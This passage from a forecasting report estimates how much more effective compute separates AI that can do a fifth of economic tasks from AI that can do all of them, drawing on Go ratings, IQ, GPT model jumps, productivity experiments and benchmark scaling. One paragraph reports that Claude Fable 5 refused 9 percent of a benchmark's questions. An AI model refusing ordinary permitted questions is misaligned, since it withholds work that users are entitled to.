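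Davidson estimates that about 2,800 rating points separate an intermediate amateur Go player from the best player in the world. Davidson also estimated, from published graphs of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points. Going from intermediate amateur to the best human level therefore takes between 4 doublings (2,800 ÷ 700) and about 9 (2,800 ÷ 300), or roughly 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute.

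However, the gap concerns paid work, and most of the people in that range couldn't earn anything by playing Go. Davidson puts the bottom of the professional range at 2,700 and the best player at 3,800. The distance from 2,400, a little below professional level, to the best player is 1,400 points, or half the full range. Crossing it takes about 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute.

These numbers depend a lot on how one reads the graphs. Greenblatt looked at a single training run of AlphaGo Zero, in which the program's rating rose from about 2,400 to about 4,000 between hours 15 and 40. The compute used grew 2.7 times over that period, so the program gained more than 1,100 points per doubling, well above Davidson's range. But Greenblatt warns that comparing moments within one run can make progress look faster than it is. The final version of the program used a bigger model and seems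 to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. AlphaGo Zero also searches through possible moves while it plays, and Greenblatt thinks the gain from training would be much smaller without this search.

### Converting compute into standard deviations

Greenblatt wanted to work out what a burst of algorithmic progress would do once AI had taken over AI research, and so needed a general way to convert effective compute into human ability. Greenblatt estimates that each order of magnitude of effective compute improves AI by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession, "with huge error bars". By the same guess, the better algorithms would also allow 3 times as many copies, running 1.25 times as fast. In a simpler version, AI rises 20-fold in rank for each order of magnitude, for example from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th best. Greenblatt prefers standard deviations,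 partly because ranks make progress beyond the best humans look too slow, but thinks ranks may be more accurate near the top of the human range.

The estimate comes mainly from exams on which the spread of human scores is known. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and scored about 1 standard deviation higher. OpenAI's later models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about 1 standard deviation higher than the one before on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. Each step used roughly 10 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Total training compute, which includes the earlier training on text, would have grown less than tenfold, so the gain per order of magnitude of total compute may have been larger.

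Greenblatt also did a version of Davidson's brain calculation, using a correlation of 0.3. It gives 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude if training compute is proportional to brain size, and 3 if it is proportional to brain size squared. The table applies each exchange rate to Davidson's two IQ ranges, which are 3.7 and 7.3 standard deviations wide. It treats a standard deviation on an exam, or in a profession, as equal to 15 IQ points. This is crude, because people who sit law school exams are not representative of the public.

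| Source of the exchange rate | Standard deviations per order of magnitude | IQ 70 to 125 | IQ 45 to 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, not squared | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| AlphaGo Zero, one training run | 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Brain size, squared | 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Greenblatt's overall estimate | 1.2 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

So the gap is two and a half to five times as wide with an exchange rate based mostly on language models as with one based on brains. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt gives more weight to the record of actual AI systems, which seems right, because the brain figures require a long extrapolation and then an analogy. Greenblatt still raises the estimated rate of return somewhat because of the brain figures, and expects AI to move closer to the brain's rate as it becomes more capable.

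The same exchange rate can also describe a single profession. In a profession with 2 million members, the best member is about 5 standard deviations above the median. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, getting from the median to the top takes about 4 orders of magnitude. This is as wide as Davidson's central estimate for the whole economy, even though it leaves out the lower half of the profession. But the median member already does the job well enough to earn a living, and much of that range may therefore be beyond what most of the profession's tasks require.

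### Ranges within one field and across fields

The reviewer doubted that Go, or any other single field, has much to do with the gap, since AI has passed through the whole human range in some fields before entering it in others. The range within one field can be too narrow, because it leaves out these differences between fields. It can also be too wide, because it includes people who couldn't earn money from the skill, and because people's skill depends on practice and motivation as well as innate ability.

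Davidson largely agrees that such results understate the gap, especially the result for Go, which is only one game. The exam scores behind Greenblatt's estimate show how much the return on compute can vary between tasks. The same increase in compute, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised scores by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and by 1.9 on an advanced school calculus exam. That is an almost fourfold difference between two written exams, and the difference could be much larger between writing legal briefs and managing a building site.

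IQ is less open to this objection because it is a general measure, practice doesn't improve it much, and some jobs require more of it than others. For example, the reviewer says that people with an IQ of about 85 probably can't make money playing Go but can make money doing other things. People with higher IQs can do more kinds of work, so a range of IQ covers a range of different tasks, as the gap does. The reviewer therefore accepts the IQ calculation as a lower bound, though possibly a very loose one because, as with the animal comparisons, AI's strengths differ from people's.

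The blog Astral Codex Ten, discussing Davidson's work in 2023, compared AI with people of low ability. These people can probably do a fifth of all jobs, so AI as capable as they are should have reached the startpoint. AI could already write coherent, correctly spelled essays, which many of these people can't, but it still seemed far from being able to do a fifth of all jobs.

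## Capability jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5

Another way to estimate the gap is to compare newer AI models with older ones, which avoids guessing how AI's abilities correspond to those of animals or people. OpenAI's GPT language models suit this well, because each generation up to GPT-4 used far more compute than the one before, and many people have tried several of them.

A forecaster estimates how much more effective compute the newer of two models took, judges how much better it is, and guesses how many improvements of that size separate AI that can do 20 percent of tasks from AI that can do all of them. Then

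gap = orders of magnitude per jump × number of jumps

Public information gives a fair idea of the size of a jump. The number of jumps is a judgement.

### Two more jumps

Davidson estimated the gap by comparing it to the jump from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020). According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, GPT-3 used about 100 times GPT-2's training compute, and its algorithms were about 3 times as efficient, so its effective compute was about 300 times as large, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson's "extremely rough sense" was that once AI could readily perform 20 percent of language tasks, about two more jumps of that size would let it perform all of them. Together, those two jumps would multiply effective compute by about 90,000, or 5 orders of magnitude.

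Davidson cut this to 4 orders of magnitude, mainly because OpenAI trained GPT-3 before the Chinchilla study showed how to use compute more efficiently. Davidson doesn't show the arithmetic, but cutting the compute for each jump by a factor of three, or about 0.5 orders of magnitude, would give this result. Each jump would fall from 2.5 to 2, and two jumps would total 4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* (Situational Awareness, 2024) that Chinchilla's findings reduced the compute needed by a factor of three or more.

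However, this cut seems to count the same improvement twice. Davidson defines the gap using 2020 methods, and the compute saved by applying the 2022 Chinchilla study is an algorithmic improvement, which already makes effective compute grow faster. Without the cut, the estimate stays at 5. On the other hand, the factor of 3 for better algorithms may be too high, because Aschenbrenner describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2. Without that factor, two jumps come to 4 before any cut.

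Astral Codex Ten applied the same reasoning to GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are separated by 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was perhaps smaller than the improvement from AI that can do a fifth of jobs to AI that can do all of them. If so, going from a fifth of jobs to all of them would take more than 2 orders of magnitude.

### The size of each jump

The table compares the size of the jump between each pair of models and shows how large Davidson's two jumps would be in total if each were that size. The sizes combine Epoch AI's estimates of physical compute with a rough allowance for algorithmic progress.

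| Jump | Physical compute | Algorithms | Total (orders of magnitude) | Two such jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 75 times | 1 to 3 times | 1.9–2.4 | 3.8–4.7 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2023) | 70 times | 10 to 100 times | 2.8–3.8 | 5.7–7.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6 to 27 times | 16 times | 2.0–2.6 | 4.0–5.3 |

The physical figures in the first two rows are based on training compute of about 4e21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3e23 for GPT-3 and 2.1e25 for GPT-4. Epoch AI worked out the GPT-4 figure from the chips OpenAI used and how long it used them. The algorithmic allowance for GPT-4 is based on Aschenbrenner's estimate of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of algorithmic gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If GPT-3 was a simple scale-up of GPT-2, nearly all of those gains came after GPT-3.

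GPT-4.5's training compute is less certain. Epoch AI lists it at 6.4e25 FLOP, only 3 times GPT-4's, but inferred this from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried the method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. More importantly, an estimate based on performance can't be used to test how much compute improves performance.

Hardware evidence avoids this circularity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did about 4e14 useful FLOP a second, roughly 40 percent of its peak, the run took between 1.2e26 and 5.7e26 FLOP, or 6 to 27 times as much as GPT-4. The allowance for algorithms in that row assumes that efficiency rose fourfold each year for two years, a rate tmychow uses for the same comparison in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

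The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was probably the largest of the three. If two more jumps of that size were needed, the gap would be about 6 to 8 orders of magnitude of training compute. But a larger jump should also cover more of the distance, so someone who was very impressed by GPT-4 might think one more would be enough, which gives a gap of about 3 to 4 orders of magnitude.

### Aschenbrenner's count

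Aschenbrenner's essay made this kind of reasoning famous. It compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its article summaries were hardly better than three random sentences from the article. GPT-3 could correct grammar and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it beat most high school students on standard exams.

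Aschenbrenner estimated that going from preschooler-level to high-school-level AI took 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude from physical compute and 1 to 2 from better algorithms, or 4.5 to 6 in total. He expected about 5 more by the end of 2027, and thought this could well produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher.

If 5 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-4 were enough for AI to do every cognitive task, and GPT-4 couldn't yet do a fifth of them, the gap would be less than 5 orders of magnitude. For example, if AI could first do a fifth of the tasks at 2 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4, the gap would be 3.

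But there are two reasons to expect a larger number. First, AI that can do an AI researcher's job may still fail at other jobs. Second, Aschenbrenner separately counts "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or getting it to reason step by step. In Davidson's framework these are better methods and count towards effective compute, so including them makes the distance from GPT-4 to the endpoint greater than 5.

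The school comparisons are also shaky. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the one for GPT-4 the essay's first "leap of faith". Exam results are some guide to a person's other abilities. A student who does well in every subject can probably also learn a summer job in a week, remember the manager's instructions, and notice when a delivery hasn't arrived. GPT-4 could pass the exams but couldn't do all of that. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that its abilities were uneven but attributes most of the weaknesses to a lack of unhobbling.

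### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 as tests of the method

According to the table, the jump in effective compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about as big as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If impressions were a good measure of progress, the two jumps should have seemed about equally impressive.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI later discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws, the regular relationships between compute and performance.

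One explanation is that the allowance for algorithms is too generous and the jump was smaller than it looks. Another is that people were no longer comparing like with like. In 2020 the obvious comparison for GPT-3 was GPT-2. By 2025, users could compare GPT-4.5 with several newer models that were cheaper or better at particular jobs, and few would have gone back to the original GPT-4. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the disappointment, and it's a problem for any estimate that starts with how impressed people were. (A more disciplined check, which tmychow describes, is to work out from earlier models how scores rise with compute and see what GPT-4.5 should have scored. But this still leaves the forecaster to turn scores into a share of tasks.)

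OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, also from 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times more compute than the last. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, because OpenAI had put more effort into training it to reason after the initial training on text. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that this reasoning training lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the initial compute.

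The jump to GPT-5 is hard to compare with the jump to GPT-4 because most tests on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were too easy by the time GPT-5 came out. On HumanEval, a programming test, OpenAI's o4-mini had already reached 99 percent. Epoch AI therefore used different tests for each jump, chosen partly because the earlier model struggled with them, and found dramatic gains both times. Choosing tests this way tends to make any jump look large, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison is subjective.

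One measure that covers GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 is the time horizon estimated by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first gain took about 70 times more physical compute and the second probably less than 27 times more, with better methods making up the difference. Expressing these gains in effective compute is again circular, because a forecaster has to infer how much the methods contributed from how well the model performs.

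### From an impression to a share of tasks

The size of the gap depends more on the number of jumps than on any of these disputes about compute. At Davidson's figure of 2.5 orders of magnitude per jump, one jump gives a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude, two give 5 and three give 7.5. A guess of two jumps, give or take one, therefore covers most of Davidson's plausible range of 1 to 8.

There was also very little evidence for the guess of two. Davidson judged what it would take to get from 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent by looking at the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Davidson estimated took AI from roughly nothing to less than 1 percent. Nobody had yet seen a jump that added even 10 percentage points.

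Davidson also worries that people may be bad at noticing differences between systems much less intelligent than themselves. An adult may think two toddlers a few months apart in age are about equally incapable, yet easily notice a small difference between two colleagues. If so, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than it felt, and the last stretch before human level is shorter than it looks. Both errors would make the guess of two jumps too high.

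Demonstrations can cause the opposite error. People who judge AI by its best work will think it's closer to doing the whole job than it is, and will underestimate how many more jumps it needs. One of GPT-2's celebrated passages, about the American Civil War, was the best of ten attempts. A model that writes one good paragraph in ten is impressive, but a company can't use it to write paragraphs unless someone checks them all.

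Finally, Davidson's guess was about language tasks. Davidson thought the full range of cognitive tasks wasn't much broader, so made only a modest adjustment, treating 4 as a soft lower bound and 5 as a very tentative best guess. This adjustment may be too small. Davidson's definition includes the plumber's perception and second-to-second decisions, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 handled only text, so trying them out gives little idea of how much compute these abilities take.

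### Measuring workers' output

In two experiments, the economist Ali Merali gave people models trained with different amounts of compute and measured how fast and how well the people worked.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave each of 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned bonuses when experienced translators graded their work highly. A text took about 10 minutes without AI and 7 with it. Among those with AI, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute reduced the time by 12.3 percent, raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. A 70-fold increase, which Merali treats as one GPT generation, would therefore reduce the time by about 23 percent and raise earnings per minute by about 30 percent. Each tenfold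 increase reduced the time by 21 percent for slower translators, compared with 5 percent for faster ones.

In a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the time by about 6 percent. This estimate is very imprecise (p ≈ 0.31), and the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in time to a reduction of about 16 percent. The two experiments may therefore have measured the same effect.

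If these slopes continued, 4 orders of magnitude more training compute would reduce a translator's time by about 41 percent and a consultant's by about 22 percent. Neither reduction is close to AI doing the work by itself. Read this way, the experiments suggest an enormous gap, since even cutting the translator's time to a tenth would take more than 17 orders of magnitude.

That reading is almost certainly wrong, because the experiments timed people working with AI. Someone still has to read the task, type a request and check the answer, and a better model doesn't make a person read much faster. In the second experiment, people with AI averaged about 4.3 out of 7 on analytical and writing tasks whether their model was weak or strong, and people without AI averaged 3.5. When Merali had the same rubric applied to the models' own answers, the grade rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in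 compute. The best models scored above 6, higher than the participants who used them.

The slope for AI working alone is more relevant to the gap, which depends on how much harder some tasks are than others. Suppose a model scores 5 on writing a report and 3 on planning a project. At 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, it would need about 4 orders of magnitude more to plan projects as well as it writes reports. The distance is probably larger in effective compute, because newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, and the algorithms likely account for some of the slope.

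In the experiment, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a basic chat interface, so the models couldn't use those tools themselves, and the difference may reflect the interface as much as the models' abilities.

Neither experiment measured how the share of tasks AI can perform grows with compute. Merali also used the results to make two forecasts of productivity across the US economy. Both take the share of tasks exposed to AI from earlier research and hold it fixed at 19.9 percent, so in them more compute makes AI more useful for those tasks but never extends it to others.

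## How much compute separates low from near-perfect benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard tests for AI models, on subjects ranging from school science to fixing software. They cover many kinds of task, and developers have run them on models of very different sizes, so they can show how much more compute AI needs for some tasks than for others. A benchmark's width is how much more compute it takes to get a nearly perfect score than a low one. The spacing between benchmarks is how much more compute it takes to master the hardest one than the easiest.

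The gap is much more like the spacing, because both depend on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wanted Davidson to put a lot more weight on comparisons between kinds of task for this reason, and found the estimate from benchmarks particularly compelling as a lower bound.

### The width of one benchmark

Scores can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, so they tend to follow an S-curve as compute grows, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A standard formula for this is

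score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (x − m)))

where x is effective compute in orders of magnitude, m is the point at which AI scores 50 percent, and s is the slope. Going from a score of p to a score of q then takes

(ln(q ÷ (1 − q)) − ln(p ÷ (1 − p))) ÷ s

orders of magnitude. From 20 to 90 percent, that is (2.20 + 1.39) ÷ s, or 3.58 ÷ s. The table gives the distances for two slopes, in orders of magnitude.

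| Slope | 20 to 50 percent | 50 to 90 percent | 20 to 90 percent | 90 to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The last column matters for work that has to be very reliable, such as driving. On this curve, getting from 90 to 99 percent takes slightly more compute than getting from 50 to 90.

How steeply scores rise depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, someone writing 1,000 questions can make them all about equally hard, and then scores rise quickly once models reach that level, or mix easy and hard questions, so that scores rise slowly over a wide range of ability. A benchmark's width therefore reflects the difference in difficulty between its easiest and hardest questions. A test that sampled every kind of paid work would have a width similar to the compute gap between AI that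 can do a fifth of economic tasks and AI that can do all of them, but most benchmarks sample only a small part of that work.

Davidson looked briefly at papers on large collections of tests and found that 2 orders of magnitude more compute improved scores by roughly 10 to 40 percent. If those are percentage points and scores rise steadily, going from 20 to 90 percent takes 3.5 to 14 orders of magnitude more compute.

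### Finnveden's extrapolations

Davidson's estimate of the compute gap between low and near-perfect scores comes from Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave scores for eight models of different sizes on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, common sense and arithmetic. Finnveden used these scores to project how larger models would perform.

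Finnveden first rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 100 meant the best possible result, a ceiling that was partly a guess. He then fitted a trend between each category's score and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Model size would have been misleading because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed. Finally, he used scaling laws from 2020 to estimate the compute needed to reach each lower loss.

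Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves. The straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90 percent, where progress tends to slow. Finnveden preferred the S-curves but thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it, since the scores so far had risen in fairly straight lines.

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that the first benchmark passes 90 percent with about 4 orders of magnitude less training compute than the last on the straight-line extrapolations, and about 5 on the S-curves. Both figures leave out the benchmark on which models did worst, Adversarial Natural Language Inference (ANLI), which tests whether a model can tell if a statement is consistent with a short description. To make it hard for AI, its makers ran three rounds in which they trained a model on all the earlier questions and then paid people to write new ones that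 fooled it. The full-sized GPT-3 had only just begun to improve on ANLI, which left almost nothing to extrapolate from. Including ANLI could have widened the gap between the first and last benchmarks but not narrowed it.

Both figures include text completion, which is very similar to GPT-3's training task. Davidson estimates that the spacing is about 4 without it.

Davidson then cut the spacing to about 3 orders of magnitude, because the Chinchilla study had since shown how to get more out of each FLOP. Davidson also added 2 orders of magnitude because economic tasks are more varied than these benchmarks, which gives a best guess of about 5, with 3 as a lower bound. Davidson gives the evidence from differences between kinds of task a weight of 4 out of 5, more than the evidence from brains, human ability or successive GPT models.

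Neither adjustment is well supported. The cut counts Chinchilla's improvement twice, as does Davidson's cut to the estimate from GPT-2 and GPT-3. Without the cut, the best guess would be 6. The size of the cut is also uncertain. In the comments under a 2022 follow-up, Finnveden tried to estimate how much Chinchilla changed the extrapolations, but the old and new studies' losses weren't comparable.

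The extra 2 orders of magnitude are a guess, but there are good reasons to add something. All the benchmarks involve language, while many jobs also involve much besides language. Tasks also vary widely in how many examples AI can learn from and in how easily answers can be checked, and it is easier to train AI to produce answers that are easy to check.

Finnveden expected a model with near-perfect scores on these benchmarks to be easy to adapt to customer service, routine personal-assistant work, and looking up papers or finding errors in code. But it probably couldn't automate most of the economy. If that's right, even the hardest benchmark is well short of AI that can do all economic tasks, and the spacing between the benchmarks covers only the lower part of Moravec's landscape.

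### How the extrapolations turned out

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, provided a test of the trend in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that its average score was right on the trend. Its scores for common sense and reading comprehension were also on trend, while its score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, was above it. Its scores for text completion, question answering and working out what pronouns refer to were below it. Finnveden didn't put much weight on the average, partly because Google had also improved on GPT-3's methods, so an on-trend score was arguably a little lower than expected. GPT-4's average was also about on trend, but only four of the benchmarks had comparable scores.

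The errors on individual benchmarks matter more than the average error for estimating the compute gap. PaLM scored below the extrapolated curve on text completion, one of the easiest categories, but made impressive gains on ANLI, the hardest. This suggests that less compute separates the easy benchmarks from the hard ones than the extrapolations implied, although results from one model are weak evidence.

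Nobody has properly checked when the last of these benchmarks passed 90 percent, because developers lost interest in them. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) identifies eight older question-answering tests that developers last ran on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90 percent.

### Putting easy and hard benchmarks on one scale

No single test suits both GPT-3 and a model from 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by linking tests through the models that had taken more than one of them. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the formula

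score = S-curve of (slope × (ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The S-curve draws partly on work by David Owen, who found in 2024 that compute predicts benchmark scores moderately well. Forecasting scores on a benchmark is hard before models have reached the steep part of its curve. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

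Their scale makes no assumption about compute, so they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models to convert it. Models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in ability should come from compute. On average, ability rose by 0.39 units for each tenfold increase in training compute, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across generations. This estimate is based on a narrow sample of four models per generation, all from one company.

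Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. These models scored about 1.81 and 2.65 on the original scale, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 11.

These figures allow a rough update of Finnveden's spacing. The curve for WinoGrande, an old test of working out which of two people or things a pronoun refers to, reaches 90 percent at an index of about 139. For FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a model scoring 50 percent has an index of about 162 and one scoring 95 percent about 176. That puts 90 percent at about 172. The two benchmarks are 33 points apart, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude, with a range of 3 to 5. This is close to Finnveden's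 result, even though FrontierMath Tier 4 is far harder than any test used on GPT-3.

At a threshold of 50 percent instead of 90, the same two curves are about 8 orders of magnitude apart, because WinoGrande's curve is so shallow. That figure is misleading, since guessing alone gets 50 percent on WinoGrande, but it shows how much the gap depends on the threshold. The assumed shape of the curve matters too. Ho and colleagues found that straight lines, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, fit the scores about as well as S-curves do. A straight line doesn't flatten near the top, so the last few points take much less compute. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, the size of a step on the index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

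### Matching people instead of reaching 90 percent

A fixed threshold also ignores how well people do. AI can take over a task when it does the task about as well as the people now paid for it, and the score this requires varies widely between tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* reports that experts scored 70 percent in one study and 81 percent in another on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On a test of simple physics shown in pictures, three volunteers got everything right. A 90 percent threshold is therefore too strict for the science questions, which are relatively easy for AI, and too lenient for the pictures, which have been relatively hard. Using human scores as the thresholds would widen the gap between the amounts of compute AI needs to pass the two tests.

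The lab also placed groups of people on Ho and colleagues' scale. On technical and scientific benchmarks, average people scored 0.55, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. At 0.39 units per order of magnitude of compute, going from average person to expert takes about 5 orders of magnitude more compute, and going from average person to top performer takes about 10. But most groups had only two to four scores.

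The lab had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks to get this sensible ranking. Those 8 were easy for people and hard for AI, and including them ranked average people above experts. This happened because researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests that were hard for AI, and had given experts difficult science tests.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four. The best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge by September 2026, but on abstract puzzles they were below every group except average people. These comparative advantages make the gap wide, and a single scale hides much of them. The data cover only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so the statistical model needed extra assumptions to produce an answer.

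### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best recent example of one benchmark's width. It was designed to be the last exam of its kind, and has 3,000 questions across dozens of subjects at the frontier of human knowledge. The best score in the paper, from early 2025, was 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent.

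OpenAI's o1, one of the best models when the exam came out, scored 2.28 on Ho and colleagues' scale, which is about 141 on the index. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the index. The 33-point difference corresponds to about 3.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, with a range of 3 to 5.

On an S-curve, going from 8 to 74 percent covers nearly the same distance as going from 20 to 90. The exam's slope is therefore about 1, as in the top row of the first table. If the curve holds, reaching 90 percent would take another 1.2 orders of magnitude of compute, unless errors in the exam make that score unattainable.

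Estimating from the time between the two scores gives a lower number. Ho and colleagues found that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude of compute at the LLaMA rate. The scores are 22 months apart, which gives about 2.6 orders of magnitude. However, progress may have been faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index's growth rate nearly doubled from April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models.

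A range of 2.5 to 5 orders of magnitude seems reasonable, but even this may be too low. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 only 0.6 units above GPT-3, which is 1.6 orders of magnitude at the LLaMA rate. But GPT-4 used 1.8 orders of magnitude more physical compute than GPT-3, before counting any better methods. Ho and colleagues do say that their scores for early models are unreliable because there is so little data.

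The two exam scores also come from different conditions, because Claude Fable 5.2 used tools and the models in the original paper did not. A summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with tools, which included web search and running code. If tools moved Claude Fable 5.2 the same distance along the curve, it would have scored about 67 percent without them. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and marked answers as wrong if the model had apparently looked them up.

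Refusals also lower scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent on a test by the firm Artificial Analysis and refused to answer 9 percent of the questions. It scored about 58 percent on the questions it answered.

The exam covers dozens of subjects, but every question has a short answer that someone can check, so it leaves out most of what makes jobs different from one another. Claude Fable 5.2 did at least as well as a professional on only about 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a high exam score is a poor guide to how much work a model can do.

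### How the choice of benchmarks affects the spacing

Researchers mostly test models on tasks near the limit of what current models can do, because a benchmark can't distinguish models that all score 0 or all score 100 percent. Epoch AI looks for unsaturated benchmarks for its index, and Phan and colleagues wrote their exam because the best models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, a popular older test.

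This makes the spacing look narrower than it is. In the earlier imaginary economy, the five tasks range from bookkeeping at 1e27 FLOP to running a company at 1e34. Researchers whose best model was trained with 1e29 FLOP might write tests of translation, programming and legal advice, which need 1e29 to 1e31. They would leave out bookkeeping, which AI had already mastered, and running a company, which no model could begin to do. Their tests would span 2 orders of magnitude, while the whole economy spans 7.

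Finnveden noticed something like this in the GPT-3 results. Performance was surprisingly similar across very different categories, partly because researchers had chosen tests of suitable difficulty for the language models of the time. This choice of tests is also Davidson's main reason for adding 2 orders of magnitude.

Selection can also have the opposite effect. Many benchmarks include only questions that an existing model got wrong, and ANLI took this further than most. Finnveden worried that if researchers keep doing this, they will end up with narrow puzzles that are unusually hard for AI and rarely come up in real work. Including such puzzles could make the spacing wider than the gap, because nobody pays people to solve them.

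Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers may also train their models to do well on it. Scores then rise faster than general ability, and the benchmark's width shrinks. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading developers had published scores with those for which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, equivalent to about 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a published score is only a crude sign that a developer trained for the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively.

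Real jobs may not take more compute than benchmarks suggest, because developers can train for valuable jobs as well as for tests, and they have much more to gain from it. If they do, those jobs will become possible with less compute than a model's general ability would suggest, and the compute gap will depend partly on which jobs they choose. This training will be harder for jobs without an answer key. A developer can check millions of answers to mathematics problems automatically, but may need years to find out whether someone ran a company well.

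## Long tasks and costlier kinds of training

Most benchmark questions take a person minutes or hours, but a lot of paid work takes weeks or months. If AI has to learn long tasks by attempting them from start to finish, it may need far more training compute for them than for short ones. The compute gap between AI that can do a fifth of economic tasks and AI that can do all of them could then be wider than benchmarks suggest.

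### Horizon length

The argument comes from a 2020 report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train very powerful AI. Cotra defined horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to the model has helped or hurt its performance, though in practice people express it as a length of time. When a model predicts the next word, the prediction can be checked at once, so the horizon length is about a second. A model that runs marketing campaigns, and is judged only on whether sales went up, might have a horizon length of months.

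Training compute is then roughly

FLOP per second of thinking × horizon length in seconds × number of data points

If model size and the number of data points stay the same, a horizon ten times longer needs ten times the compute. So horizon length contributes this much to the gap:

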